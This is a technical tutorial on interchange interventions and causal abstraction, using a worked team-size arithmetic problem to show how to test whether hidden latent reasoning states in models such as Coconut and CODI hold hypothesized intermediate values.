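# Testing whether latent reasoning steps follow a hypothesized algorithm by swapping states between inputs

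## Latent reasoning and the algorithm it is supposed to follow

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On problems that take several steps, many models first write out the steps, called a chain of thought, and then give the answer. Suppose a team has 3 members and recruits 5 more, after which every member recruits another 2. To find the team's final size, a model might write 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24. A latent reasoning model instead does this intermediate work in hidden vectors, which are long lists of numbers that it never turns into words. For the team problem, it produces a handful of these vectors and then prints 24.

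Latent reasoning is attractive because it is fast. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) timed GPT-2, a small, old language model, at 0.17 seconds per maths problem when it wrote out its steps and 0.062 seconds when it used latent ones. But nobody can read the latent steps. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) count this as a safety problem, because written reasoning gives overseers something to monitor, even if it does not always match what the model computes.

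Experiments are then needed to find out whether the vectors contain an 8 and a 16, and whether the model uses them to reach 24. The most direct experiment is to take a vector from the model's run on one problem, put it into the run on another, and compare the new answer with the one the hypothesized algorithm predicts. Research on the internals of latent reasoning models has mostly focused on two designs, Coconut and CODI, and on small networks. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, for example, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied versions of both designs built on GPT-2, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion.

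### One pass through a transformer

Both designs start from a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *MMNeuron* (2024) writes the update as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$ and $F_l(h_l)$ is the layer's contribution. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and picks the next token from those scores. Since layers add to the stream, a quantity that an early layer puts there can still be there at the end, whether or not any later layer does anything with it.

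Positions in the text exchange information through attention. At each layer, every position computes a key vector and a value vector from its residual stream. A later position compares its own query vector with the earlier keys and adds a weighted mix of the corresponding values to its residual stream. Later tokens cannot change earlier positions, so the model can compute each key and value once and store them in the key-value cache.

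When the model outputs the answer to the team problem, its cache still holds keys and values for the 3, the 5 and the 2 in the question. A model with latent steps therefore always has another route to the answer, directly from the question, that bypasses those steps.

### Feeding a hidden state back in

An ordinary model turns its final hidden vector into a token and then takes that token as its next input. A latent reasoning model skips the token. In the notation of Aswal and colleagues, slightly simplified,

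$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \dots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $F$ is the whole transformer, and $h_t$ is the vector it computes at the last position of the last layer. The function $g$ either leaves $h_t$ as it is or applies a small learned transformation. Its output $e_{t+1}$ is the latent state, which the model takes as input in place of the next token's vector.

At $t = 0$ there are no latent states, so the model runs on just the question and a marker that opens the latent phase, and $g$ turns the resulting $h_0$ into $e_1$. The next pass takes the question and $e_1$ and gives $e_2$. After $K$ latent steps, a closing marker ends the phase, and the model decodes its answer token by token, conditional on $x$ and $e_1$ to $e_K$.

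A token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a latent state in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 continuous coordinates, so a good deal more can pass from one step to the next. Each latent state can also affect the answer along two paths. It shapes the later latent states, and it leaves its own keys and values in the cache at every layer, where the answer position can attend to them directly. (The last latent state has no latent successor and works only through the cache.)

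In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) present Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), which feeds the last hidden state back unchanged, so $g$ is the identity function. They fix the number of latent steps in advance, after finding that a classifier trained to decide when to stop worked about as well.

Latent reasoning is difficult to train because no data set contains correct latent states to imitate. Hao and colleagues start from written solutions and remove them in stages. The model first learns to write full solutions. Stage $k$ then replaces the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent steps. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, they set $c = 2$ and use three such stages, then remove any remaining written steps while keeping six latent steps. On the team problem, stage 1 would replace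 "3 + 5 = 8" with two latent steps and then require the model to write "8 × 2 = 16". Stage 2 would give it four latent steps and require it to write "8 + 16 = 24".

The training loss covers only the text after the latent steps. As Hao and colleagues stress, this trains a latent state to help predict that text rather than to compress the step it replaced. These two goals are similar in the team problem, because the model can hardly write "8 × 2 = 16" without the 8, but it could also get the 8 by redoing the addition from the question.

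Coconut, using GPT-2 as its base model, solved 34.1% of GSM8K test problems. GPT-2 solved 16.5% when trained only on questions and answers, and 42.9% when trained with a written chain of thought. When Hao and colleagues skipped the training stages and trained directly on the final format, accuracy was 14.4%. The six extra vectors therefore didn't help by themselves, and the gain depended on training in stages that included written steps.

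CODI drops the stages and uses self-distillation, in which one network serves as both teacher and student. As teacher, the network takes in the question and a written solution, and learns to predict the solution and the answer. As student, it takes in only the question, produces six latent states, and learns to predict the answer. CODI's $g$ is a two-layer network followed by a normalization. Shen and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of the teacher's prediction loss, the student's prediction loss, and a distillation loss that links the student to the teacher.

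The teacher and student terms are ordinary next-token losses. The distillation term compares the teacher's and student's hidden vectors at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer. It averages their absolute differences over all layers and adjusts only the student's vectors, moving them toward the teacher's.

CODI's accuracy depends heavily on distillation at that one position. On GSM8K with GPT-2, it reached 43.7% with the distillation term and 24.5% without it. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write out its reasoning reached 44.1%, almost the same as CODI. The gap was wider on the Llama model, where CODI reached 55.6% and written reasoning reached 61.6%.

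### The team problem as a causal model

CODI's training data suggest a fairly specific guess about what its latent states contain. In the main data set the written solutions have no prose in them, only strings of equations such as 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24. Shen and colleagues also cut the last equation from each solution during training, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it without encoding any reasoning. (When they left it in, accuracy dropped to 31.7%.)

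In the team problem, the teacher's context contains "3 + 5 = 8" and "8 × 2 = 16" when it reaches the colon. The student has to produce nearly the same vector there, with six latent states in place of the equations. A natural way to do this is to store 8 and 16 in some of those states. None of them needs to store 24, because the teacher has not yet produced it at the colon.

The guess could still be wrong, because no term in the loss applies directly to the latent states. Any computation that produces the right vector at the colon will do, including arithmetic on the question's numbers at the last moment. The guess has somewhat less support for Coconut, whose latent states never had to reproduce a hidden vector shaped by a written solution.

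To test the guess one has to write it down as a causal model, that is, a set of variables with an equation for each, in which one can override any variable and work out what follows. Let the team have $X$ members and recruit $Y$, and let each member then recruit $Z$ more:

$$S_1 = X + Y, \qquad S_2 = S_1 \times Z, \qquad A = S_1 + S_2.$$

With $(X, Y, Z) = (3, 5, 2)$, this gives $S_1 = 8$, $S_2 = 16$ and the answer $A = 24$. The whole model is the hypothesized algorithm, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are its intermediate variables.

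The equations also determine what happens when someone sets an intermediate variable by hand. If they set $S_1$ to 10, $S_2$ becomes 20 and the answer becomes 30. If they set $S_2$ to 20 and leave $S_1$ at 8, the answer is 28. The answers differ because $S_1$ affects the final sum both directly and through $S_2$. A network that followed this algorithm would have to show the same difference.

Correct answers alone cannot show whether the network follows the hypothesized algorithm. The total also equals $(X + Y) \times (1 + Z)$, which for the same numbers is 8 × 3. An algorithm that uses this formula solves every team problem and also computes $S_1$, but it never computes $S_2$, which is 16 here. A network could score 100% on team problems while following either algorithm or neither, so the evidence has to come from its internal states.

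### Why decoding a value is not enough

The simplest way to examine the latent steps is to try to decode the intermediate values from their vectors. The logit lens applies the model's own output step directly to a residual stream vector from some layer, skipping the remaining layers. It normalizes the vector, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "8" scores highest at some latent step, the vector there points toward the token "8". *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, which, unlike the logit lens, need labelled examples. One collects the vectors from many problems, labels each with the true value of $S_1$, and fits a linear function that predicts the label from the vector.

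The expected numbers do appear in readouts of this kind. Hao and colleagues decoded the first latent state of Coconut and often found possible intermediate values of the calculation. Shen and colleagues tested CODI more systematically. For problems that the model answered correctly, they compared the top five tokens decoded from its latent states with the intermediate results in the reference solution. The match rate was 97.1% for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three.

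Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write out only the kind of numbers they had decoded. It scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the operators included, well below CODI's 43.7%. They conclude that the latent states hold more than the decoded numbers. That seems plausible, but the models were also trained by different methods, which could explain some of the gap.

None of this shows whether the model uses the 8. In the team problem, $S_1$ is $X + Y$, so if $X$ and $Y$ are each linearly decodable from a latent state, a linear probe can also decode their sum, even if the network never added them. If the network did add them, the sum may still be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information, which stays in the residual stream while the answer comes from elsewhere, such as the question's entries in the cache. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and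 Pan (2026) report a case in CODI where an intermediate value was decodable at all six latent steps, although the later steps had no measurable effect on the answer. Aswal and colleagues could decode similar numbers from comparison models that lack the latent feedback loop.

A readout can also miss a value that the network holds. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens systematically favours some vocabulary items until the very end of the network, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that the lens gives no plausible predictions in some models. If "16" does not appear in the readout, the network may still hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix does not pick out.

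To find out whether a value matters, one has to change it, and the standard way to do this is the interchange intervention. The method goes back to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which moved vectors between runs of BERT, an earlier language model, and checked BERT's judgments of whether one sentence follows from another against a small algorithm for negation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then connected the method to a formal theory of when an algorithm describes a network, illustrated with a network that adds two numbers and then a third.

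## Swapping a latent state between two inputs

An interchange intervention, or swap, replaces a latent state in the model's run on one input, the base, with a state from its run on another input, the source. In this example, the base is the team problem with $(X, Y, Z) = (3, 5, 2)$, where $S_1 = 8$, $S_2 = 16$ and the answer is 24. The source is a team of 4 that recruits 6 more, after which every member recruits another 3, so $S_1 = 10$, $S_2 = 30$ and the answer is 40.

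### One swap, step by step

Suppose the hypothesis is that the third latent state holds $S_1$. The experimenter runs the model on the source and stores its third latent state. Then they run the model on the base, let it produce its first two latent states, and replace the third with the stored one. The model then produces the remaining latent states and decodes an answer, with the question about 3, 5 and 2 still in its context. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, there is no randomness, so any change in the answer must come from the swap.

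To find the expected answer, the experimenter makes the matching change in the hypothesized algorithm. Running it on the base with $S_1$ set to 10 gives the counterfactual answer 30. The swap succeeds if the model also answers 30, and the share of successes over many pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interchange interventions for any causal model with inputs and outputs, so the same definition covers the network and the algorithm.

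Neither problem has the answer 30. To reach it by the hypothesized route, the model has to combine the source's team of 10 with the base's 2 recruits per member. If the state held $S_2$ instead, the swap would set $S_2$ to 30 and leave $S_1$ at 8, which gives 38. The pair therefore separates four cases:

| What the swap moved | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 + 8 × 2 | 24 |
| $S_1$ only | 10 + 10 × 2 | 30 |
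| $S_2$ only | 8 + 30 | 38 |
| Everything | 10 + 30 | 40 |

An answer such as 7, which fits none of these rows, would show that the swap disturbed the computation, but not that it moved either variable. An experimenter who counted only how often the answer changed would count 7 and 30 alike. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) likewise argue in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that a drop in accuracy shows that written reasoning tokens matter, but can't show that a particular step carries particular content to the answer. They therefore built their inputs so that each swap had one predicted answer.

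The last row of the table is ambiguous because $A = S_1 + S_2$, so a state that carries both intermediate variables and a state that already carries the finished answer would both give 40. If the two variables are at different steps, the experimenter can distinguish these cases by using two source inputs, which the definition by Geiger and colleagues allows. For example, $S_1 = 10$ could come from (4, 6, 3), whose answer is 40, and $S_2 = 12$ from (1, 2, 4), whose answer is 15. The output would then be 22 if the states carry the intermediate variables, and 40 or 15 if the model copies a finished answer.

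### Choosing the pairs

Many pairs are less useful than this one. Let primes mark the source's values. The four answers are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{nothing moved:}\quad & S_1(1+Z) \\
S_1 \text{ moved:}\quad & S_1'(1+Z) \\
S_2 \text{ moved:}\quad & S_1 + S_1'Z' \\
\text{everything moved:}\quad & S_1'(1+Z').
\end{aligned}
$$

The counterfactual answer must differ from the base answer, because otherwise a successful swap looks the same as one that did nothing. For $S_1$ in the team problem, any source with a different $S_1$ meets this condition. In other tasks, a different intermediate value can still lead to the same answer. Liang and Pan trained CODI on a task that repeatedly multiplies a running value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, the running values 3 and 8 both lead to 31. They prove that for an input $x$, groups of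 $\gcd(x, 50)$ running values lead to the same result, so here ten values share each result. The experimenter has to compare the predicted answers as well as the values of the variable.

The counterfactual answer must also differ from the source's own answer, which for $S_1$ requires $Z' \neq Z$. If the source were (4, 6, 2), moving $S_1$ and moving everything would both give 30. Liang and Pan swapped states between inputs that share the last input, so their counterfactual answer is always the source's answer. Any trace of the last input in the state is therefore the same in both runs and cannot disturb the result. But a switch to the source's answer doesn't by itself show whether the state carried the running value or the final answer.

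The pair of inputs also needs to distinguish between rival hypotheses. With the source (1, 3, 1), moving $S_1$ gives 4 × 3 = 12 and moving $S_2$ gives 8 + 4 = 12, so the output doesn't show which variable the state held. The pair (3, 5, 2) and (4, 6, 3) avoids this problem, but 30 is both the counterfactual answer for $S_1$ and the source's $S_2$. A model could therefore print 30 by copying a number from the swapped state, without doing any further arithmetic. This happens whenever $Z' = Z + 1$, because then $S_1'(1+Z) = S_1'Z'$. The source (4, 6, 4) avoids the coincidence because its $S_2$ is 40, while moving $S_1$ still gives 30.

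If $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each range uniformly from 1 to 10, 10% of random pairs share $Z$, 9% have $Z' = Z + 1$, and 6.7% share $S_1$. About 24% of random pairs meet at least one of these conditions and are therefore unsuitable for testing $S_1$.

Swapping $S_1$ cannot rule out some rival algorithms, whichever pair of inputs is used. For example, the formula $(X + Y) \times (1 + Z)$ also predicts 30 when $S_1$ becomes 10. Swapping $S_2$ can distinguish the two formulas, because the alternative's other intermediate quantity is $1 + Z$. Changing that from 3 to 4 gives 8 × 4 = 32, whereas swapping $S_2$ gives 38. The answer after swapping $S_1$ also doesn't show whether the state held the sum 10 or the separate numbers 4 and 6, since both lead to 30. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to swap only part of the state, so that one addend moves without the other.

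Same-value pairs test whether anything in the state besides $S_1$ affects the answer. The source (2, 6, 5) also has $S_1 = 8$, but its answer is 48. If the third state contributes only $S_1$ to the answer, replacing it with this source's state should leave the answer at 24. An answer of 48 would mean that the state also carried $Z$, $S_2$ or the final answer. A state that the model never uses would also pass this test, so same-value pairs only help at a site where different-value pairs change the answer.

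These cases are harder to tell apart when a task has few possible answers. Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. Their base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and their source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), and the answer to both is False. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and replacing either one with its value from the source gives True. If the answer becomes True, the experimenter knows that one variable moved but not which one. If it stays False, either both variables moved or neither did. With yes-or-no answers, the experimenter therefore needs several base-source pairs to separate cases that a single pair of team problems can separate.

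It also helps if the new value can occur together with the values that remain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists incompatibility between a patched value and its new context as one reason patching can mislead. Setting $S_2$ to 30 while $S_1$ stays at 8 creates such a mismatch, because no whole number of recruits per member turns 8 into 30. With (4, 6, 4) as the source, $S_2$ becomes 40, which is 8 × 5. The prompt still gives 2 recruits per member, but the model could have seen a team of 8 with 40 recruits in training.

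Finally, the model should solve both problems without a swap, or the four predictions have no clear meaning. The conclusions then apply only to problems the model can solve, which may be few. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 usable runs from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters but only 120 of 250 from one with 1.7 billion.

### Choosing the site in a latent chain

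A latent state is the output of one pass and the input to the next, so papers number it differently. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses $z_3$ for the third vector the model takes as input. In Aswal and colleagues' notation, the same vector comes from $h_2$, the previous pass's hidden state. Here, "step 3" means the third fed-back vector, $e_3$. Passing it through the layers produces $h_3$ and then $e_4$.

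Replacing $e_3$ itself tests whether the vector passed from one step to the next carries $S_1$. The source's vector then goes through all the layers at its position. Those layers also attend to the base question and the base's first two latent states, so information from the base can mix in immediately.

Replacing the residual stream at a single layer tests a narrower claim about depth, for example that the model has $S_1$ at this position by layer 8. The layers above continue from the source's vector, but the keys and values at and below the point of the swap can still come from the base, and later positions can attend to them. One has to try many depths and positions to find where a swap matters. For inputs of three numbers, Liang and Pan patched their three-layer network at four depths and twelve positions, for a total of 48 interventions per altered input.

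When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane swapped states at written steps in the larger Qwen3 model, the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. In a latent chain, even the last layer matters, because its output vector becomes the next input. Replacing the residual stream after the last layer at step 3 is therefore a swap of $e_4$.

Replacing the residual stream at all layers in step 3 also replaces $h_3$, and with it $e_4$. If the model works out $S_2$ during that pass, the swap changes both variables, and the prediction is 40 instead of 30.

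Replacing only the cached keys and values at step 3 avoids this. The experimenter lets the base pass finish, so that $e_4$ comes from the base, and then puts the source's keys and values into the cache. The swap now affects only what later positions get from step 3 through attention, so it tests whether they get $S_1$ from there. In a related method, Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to chosen cached positions. Blocking shows whether the answer depends on information from those positions, while a cache swap can also show which value it gets from them.

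The experimenter can also swap several steps at once, which helps if more than one state holds the same value. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step of a written reasoning chain almost never had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. A latent chain may be redundant in the same way. If $e_3$ and $e_4$ both hold $S_1$, swapping only $e_3$ changes its value to 10 but leaves an 8 in $e_4$, unless the model recomputes $e_4$ from the new $e_3$. Swapping both states removes this conflict.

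But swapping more steps at once makes the prediction less specific. Chang and colleagues replaced the entire latent sequence of one problem with that of another. In the team problem, if the sequence holds both $S_1$ and $S_2$, the model should answer 40 after such a swap. That answer would show that the latent states matter, but not which state holds which variable or whether the model follows the hypothesized algorithm.

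### Recomputing or freezing the later steps

After replacing $e_3$, the experimenter has to decide what happens to $e_4$, $e_5$ and $e_6$. The usual choice is to let the model recompute them. Li and colleagues define their interventions on latent steps this way, although the replacement in their main tests is a vector of zeros. For a swap at step 3,

$$\tilde e_3 = e_3', \qquad \tilde e_{t+1} = g\big(F(x, e_1, e_2, \tilde e_3, \dots, \tilde e_t)\big) \quad \text{for } t \ge 3.$$

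Here $e_3'$ is the source's state, the tildes mark states that the swap can affect, and $x$ is still the base question.

Suppose the model stores $S_1$ at step 3 and computes $S_2$ by step 5. If the model recomputes the later steps after the swap, $S_2$ becomes 20 and the predicted answer is 10 + 20 = 30. This prediction includes the effect of $S_1$ through every path to the answer. If the experimenter instead freezes the later steps at their base values, $S_2$ stays at 16 and the predicted answer is 10 + 16 = 26. A frozen swap tests whether the answer position takes $S_1$ directly from step 3 for the final addition.

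The experimenter can also test the path through $S_2$ alone. They first swap $S_1$ in the base run, let the model recompute, and store the new fifth state, which should hold $S_2 = 20$. Then they insert that state into an otherwise unchanged base run. Since $S_1$ is still 8 there, the predicted answer is 8 + 20 = 28. Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the inserted state itself comes from an intervention. The direct path should add 2 to the answer and the path through $S_2$ should add 4, which sum to the 6 predicted for the full swap.

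| Treatment of the later steps | Path it tests | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | All paths from $S_1$ | 30 |
| Freeze at base values | $S_1$ to the final addition | 26 |
| Insert only the recomputed $S_2$ | $S_1$ through $S_2$ | 28 |

So an experimenter who freezes the later steps and still expects 30 will count correct behaviour as failure. An experimenter can also count failure as correct behaviour. If the model answers 26 when it was free to recompute, the swap changed the $S_1$ used in the final addition but not the one used in the multiplication. The model may have computed $S_2$ before step 3, or it may have computed it afterwards from an 8 that it got elsewhere.

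To test the direct path, the experimenter also has to freeze the keys and values at all later latent positions, along with the fed-back vectors. If the experimenter fixes $e_4$ at its base value but lets the layers at its position run, those layers attend to step 3 and can write the 10 into their own keys and values. The answer position can then get the new number from step 4 even though $e_4$ never changed.

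The path a model uses isn't obvious in advance. Li and colleagues measured how changing one latent step affected later ones and found that the influence often skipped the steps in between. A test that assumes each state affects only the next could therefore check the wrong path for $S_1$.

### The prompt as a way around the swap

After a swap at step 3, the base question is still in the cache, so the later latent steps and the answer position can attend to it. Suppose $e_3$ held $S_1$ in the base run and the model used it. After the swap, the model gets 10 from $e_3$, but step 4 can also add 3 and 5 again to get 8. If the model then relies on the 8, the answer is 24, and the swap fails even though $e_3$ held the variable.

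*PatchLens* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of such tests. If the output moves toward the source's, the replaced activation was sufficient to cause that behaviour in the new context, and if nothing changes, the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. The second inference is too strong for latent chains, because an unchanged answer shows only that this state, replaced alone, doesn't control the answer on this pair. The state may still have held $S_1$, and the model might have used it if it hadn't conflicted with the prompt.

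Even replacing every latent state leaves the original prompt in place. Chang and colleagues say that their whole-sequence transplant biased the model toward the other problem's answer, but it flipped only 2.5% of answers. This could be because the model works mostly from the prompt or because its latent states contain little useful information.

The model may also use the prompt for only part of the calculation. If it recomputes the 8 for the multiplication but uses the swapped 10 in the final addition, it gets 10 + 16 = 26. If it uses the swapped 10 for the multiplication and the recomputed 8 in the addition, it gets 8 + 20 = 28. Recording these answers separately is useful, since both suggest that the model used the swapped value in one of the two steps.

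Cutting the latent steps and the answer off from the prompt isn't a suitable remedy, because the prediction of 30 depends on the prompt. The state is only supposed to hold $S_1$, so the model has to get $Z = 2$ from elsewhere, most naturally from the prompt. On short problems in their task, Liang and Pan found that the latent states supplied the running value, while the answer position took the last input almost directly from the prompt. A direct route from the prompt can therefore be part of the algorithm.

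A more selective remedy is to block attention after step 3 to the 3 and the 5, but not to the 2. This may not be enough either, because the transformer processes the whole question before it produces any latent state. Later words in the question attend to the 3 and the 5, so their keys and values may already contain an 8.

If the route can't be closed, one can still estimate the largest achievable effect. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did this for written steps. Their problems were chains of invented facts, and each swap should have changed the answer to a specific invented name. In the larger model, swaps at the written step produced that name 76.9% of the time. When they instead changed the model's states at the underlying fact in the prompt and let it write its reasoning again, they got the predicted name 83% of the time. Inserting the same replacement states at a random position produced it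 11.3% of the time. These two figures provide reference points for judging whether 76.9% is high.

The same comparison works for the team problem. One copies the model's states at the numbers 4 and 6 in the source question to the 3 and the 5 in the base question, then recomputes everything. This should also give 30. If it rarely does, the model has trouble with the altered input, and a low score at step 3 is weak evidence about that step. If it usually gives 30 while the swap at step 3 usually gives 24, the model probably either carries $S_1$ to the answer by another route or rebuilds it.

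### The procedure as pseudocode

The following pseudocode swaps one fed-back vector. `F`, `g` and `K` mean the same as before. `H` is the hypothesized algorithm, in which the experimenter can set $S_1$ or $S_2$ by hand. List indices start at 1.

```
function run(x, k = none, new_state = none, frozen = {}):
    states = []
    for t = 1 to K:
        e = g(F(x, states))            # prompt and all states so far
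        if t in frozen: e = frozen[t]  # optional
        if t == k:      e = new_state  # the swap
        append e to states
    return states, decode(x, states)

function swap_test(base, source, k):
    base_states,   base_answer   = run(base)
    source_states, source_answer = run(source)
    if base_answer != H(base) or source_answer != H(source):
        return "skip: the model fails one of the problems"

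    predictions = {
        "no effect":        H(base),                    # 24
        "S1 moved":         H(base, S1 = S1(source)),   # 30
        "S2 moved":         H(base, S2 = S2(source)),   # 38
        "everything moved": H(source)                   # 40
    }
    if any two predictions are equal:
        return "skip: the pair cannot separate them"

    _, output = run(base, k, source_states[k])
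    if output matches a prediction:
        return its label
    return "other"
```

The code leaves `frozen` empty, so the model recomputes all later states. Filling it with the base's later states fixes only the fed-back vectors, not their keys and values, so a full freeze needs extra code. Same-value pairs need a separate test because the check for equal predictions would reject them. The check also doesn't detect when the counterfactual answer equals the source's $S_2$, so the experimenter has to exclude sources with $Z' = Z + 1$ beforehand.

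Each run of `swap_test` tests one pair at one step. Locating $S_1$ requires running it on many pairs at all $K$ steps and counting the labels at each step. If the hypothesis is right and the prompt doesn't interfere, "S1 moved" should be common at the step that holds $S_1$. At a later step, the model may already have used $S_1$ in the multiplication, so the same swap could give 26 and be labeled "other".

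### Averaged vectors and corrupted inputs

Some experiments insert an average of latent states from many inputs instead of a state from one source. To set $S_1$ to 10, the experimenter averages the third latent state across many problems in which the team reaches 10 members but the addends, recruiting rates and wording differ. Details that vary independently of $S_1$ tend to cancel out. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important* does something similar with written chains, inserting the same reasoning step into ten randomly chosen chains and averaging the resulting activations.

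The target for $S_1$ is still 30. But there is no longer a single source answer, so the experimenter can't use a match with that answer to detect that everything moved. Averaging also doesn't remove quantities that depend on $S_1$. Larger teams recruit more people in total, so the typical $S_2$ still differs between an average over teams of 10 and an average over teams of 8.

The average may also be a vector that the model never produces on any input. In the framework of Geiger and colleagues, a state gets its meaning from an input that produces it. For example, if (4, 6, 3) produces a state, that state stands for the input's value of $S_1$. An average that no input produces has no meaning in this sense. If the model answers 30 after receiving the average, that is good evidence that the average contains a usable 10. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may not handle such a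 vector well.

Clean-into-corrupted patching has a different purpose. The experimenter takes a problem that the model solves, changes part of the input so that the answer changes, and then inserts states from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the original answer. Liang and Pan corrupted one input number at a time by doubling it (and keeping the remainder after division by 50). They measured recovery as

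$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{baseline}}{\text{clean} - \text{baseline}},$$

where each term is the share of runs that give the clean answer: in the corrupted run with the patch, in the corrupted run without it, and in the clean run. A lift of 1 means full recovery, and 0 means none.

In the team problem, doubling the 5 turns (3, 5, 2) into (3, 10, 2) and changes the answer from 24 to 39. If a clean state that holds $S_1 = 8$ replaces its counterpart in the corrupted run, the result is 8 × 3 = 24. In swap terms, the corrupted problem is the base and the clean one is the source. Both have the same $Z$, so the counterfactual answer equals the source's answer. Full recovery therefore doesn't show whether the state holds only $S_1$ or everything.

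This kind of patching is nevertheless good at showing which states carry the effect of a particular input number. If the experimenter corrupts the 2 instead, say to 4, then $S_1$ is 8 in both runs. Patching in a clean state that holds only $S_1$ leaves the corrupted answer at 40, while patching in one that holds $S_2 = 16$ restores 24. Comparing the two corruptions can therefore suggest which steps to try first. A swap with (4, 6, 3) then tests a more specific claim about one of those steps, because the model has to produce an answer that is correct for neither problem.

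## What counts as success under causal abstraction

A swap that turns 24 into 30 agrees with the hypothesized algorithm, but the algorithm also predicts the results of very many other swaps. Causal abstraction theory specifies what all these results must be for the algorithm to describe the network correctly. It treats the algorithm and the network as causal models. The algorithm's variables are $X$, $Y$, $Z$, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $A$, and the network's are its activations.

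### The exact requirement

After an intervention on the network, there are two ways to work out the result in the algorithm's terms. The experimenter can run the altered network and translate its activations into values of the algorithm's variables, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. If the algorithm is a correct description, both ways give the same values every time. In slightly simplified notation, Geiger and colleagues require

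$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every allowed intervention $i$. Here $\mathcal N_i$ is the network under the intervention, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm, and $\mathrm{Run}$ returns the values of all variables. The function $\tau$ translates network states into variable values, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

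In the team problem, let $i$ replace the third latent state of (3, 5, 2) with the one from (4, 6, 3). Then $\omega(i)$ sets $S_1$ to 10, and the algorithm computes $S_2 = 20$ and $A = 30$. Translating the altered network's activations must give the same three values. If the network printed 30 while the state assigned to $S_2$ still represented 16, it would fail this requirement even though its answer was correct.

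The allowed interventions are those that $\omega$ can translate. They include swapping $S_1$, swapping $S_2$, and swapping both from different sources, and a single mismatch among these violates the requirement. The requirement doesn't cover adding random noise to $e_3$, because that corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

### The alignment map

The requirement is meaningful only once we specify which part of the network stands for which variable. An alignment map specifies this in two parts. The first assigns each variable $V$ a set of network activations, $\Pi_V$. These sets can't overlap, and activations that match no variable go into a leftover set. The second is a function $\pi_V$ for each variable, which turns the activations in $\Pi_V$ into a value of $V$.

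For the team problem, $\Pi_{S_1}$ might be the 768 coordinates of $e_3$, $\Pi_{S_2}$ those of $e_5$, and $\Pi_A$ the scores for the output tokens. The function $\pi_A$ picks the token with the highest score. The choice of $\pi_{S_1}$ is less obvious, because nobody knows in advance which vectors stand for 10. Geiger and colleagues use the inputs to define it. If (4, 6, 3) produces a certain vector at $e_3$, that vector stands for 10, because the algorithm computes 10 for $S_1$ on that input.

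This construction would fail if (3, 5, 2) and (4, 6, 2) produced exactly the same vector at $e_3$, because that vector would have to stand for both 8 and 10. The inputs (3, 5, 2) and (2, 6, 5) can produce different vectors that both stand for 8, as long as the network treats the two vectors alike wherever the algorithm uses $S_1$. The same-value pairs described earlier test whether it does.

The sets and functions determine $\tau$ and $\omega$. $\tau$ applies each $\pi_V$ to its own set of activations, and $\omega$ turns the replacement of a whole set into a new value for the matching variable. If the exact requirement holds with this $\tau$ and $\omega$, then $\mathcal H$ is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

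Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three simplifications. In the team problem, these are dropping the leftover activations, treating the 768 coordinates of $e_3$ as a single variable, and treating all vectors that stand for 8 as a single value. The network still passes information from $e_3$ through $e_4$ even though the description omits $e_4$, so a swap of $S_1$ should let the network recompute the later steps. Freezing $e_5$ at its base value is a second intervention that sets $S_2$ to 16, so the prediction for a frozen swap is 26.

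One can check the requirement completely if the network is small enough. Geiger and colleagues built such a network by hand for the task with two pairs of shapes. Three shapes in four positions give 81 possible inputs. There are then 6,561 base-source pairs for swapping one intermediate variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

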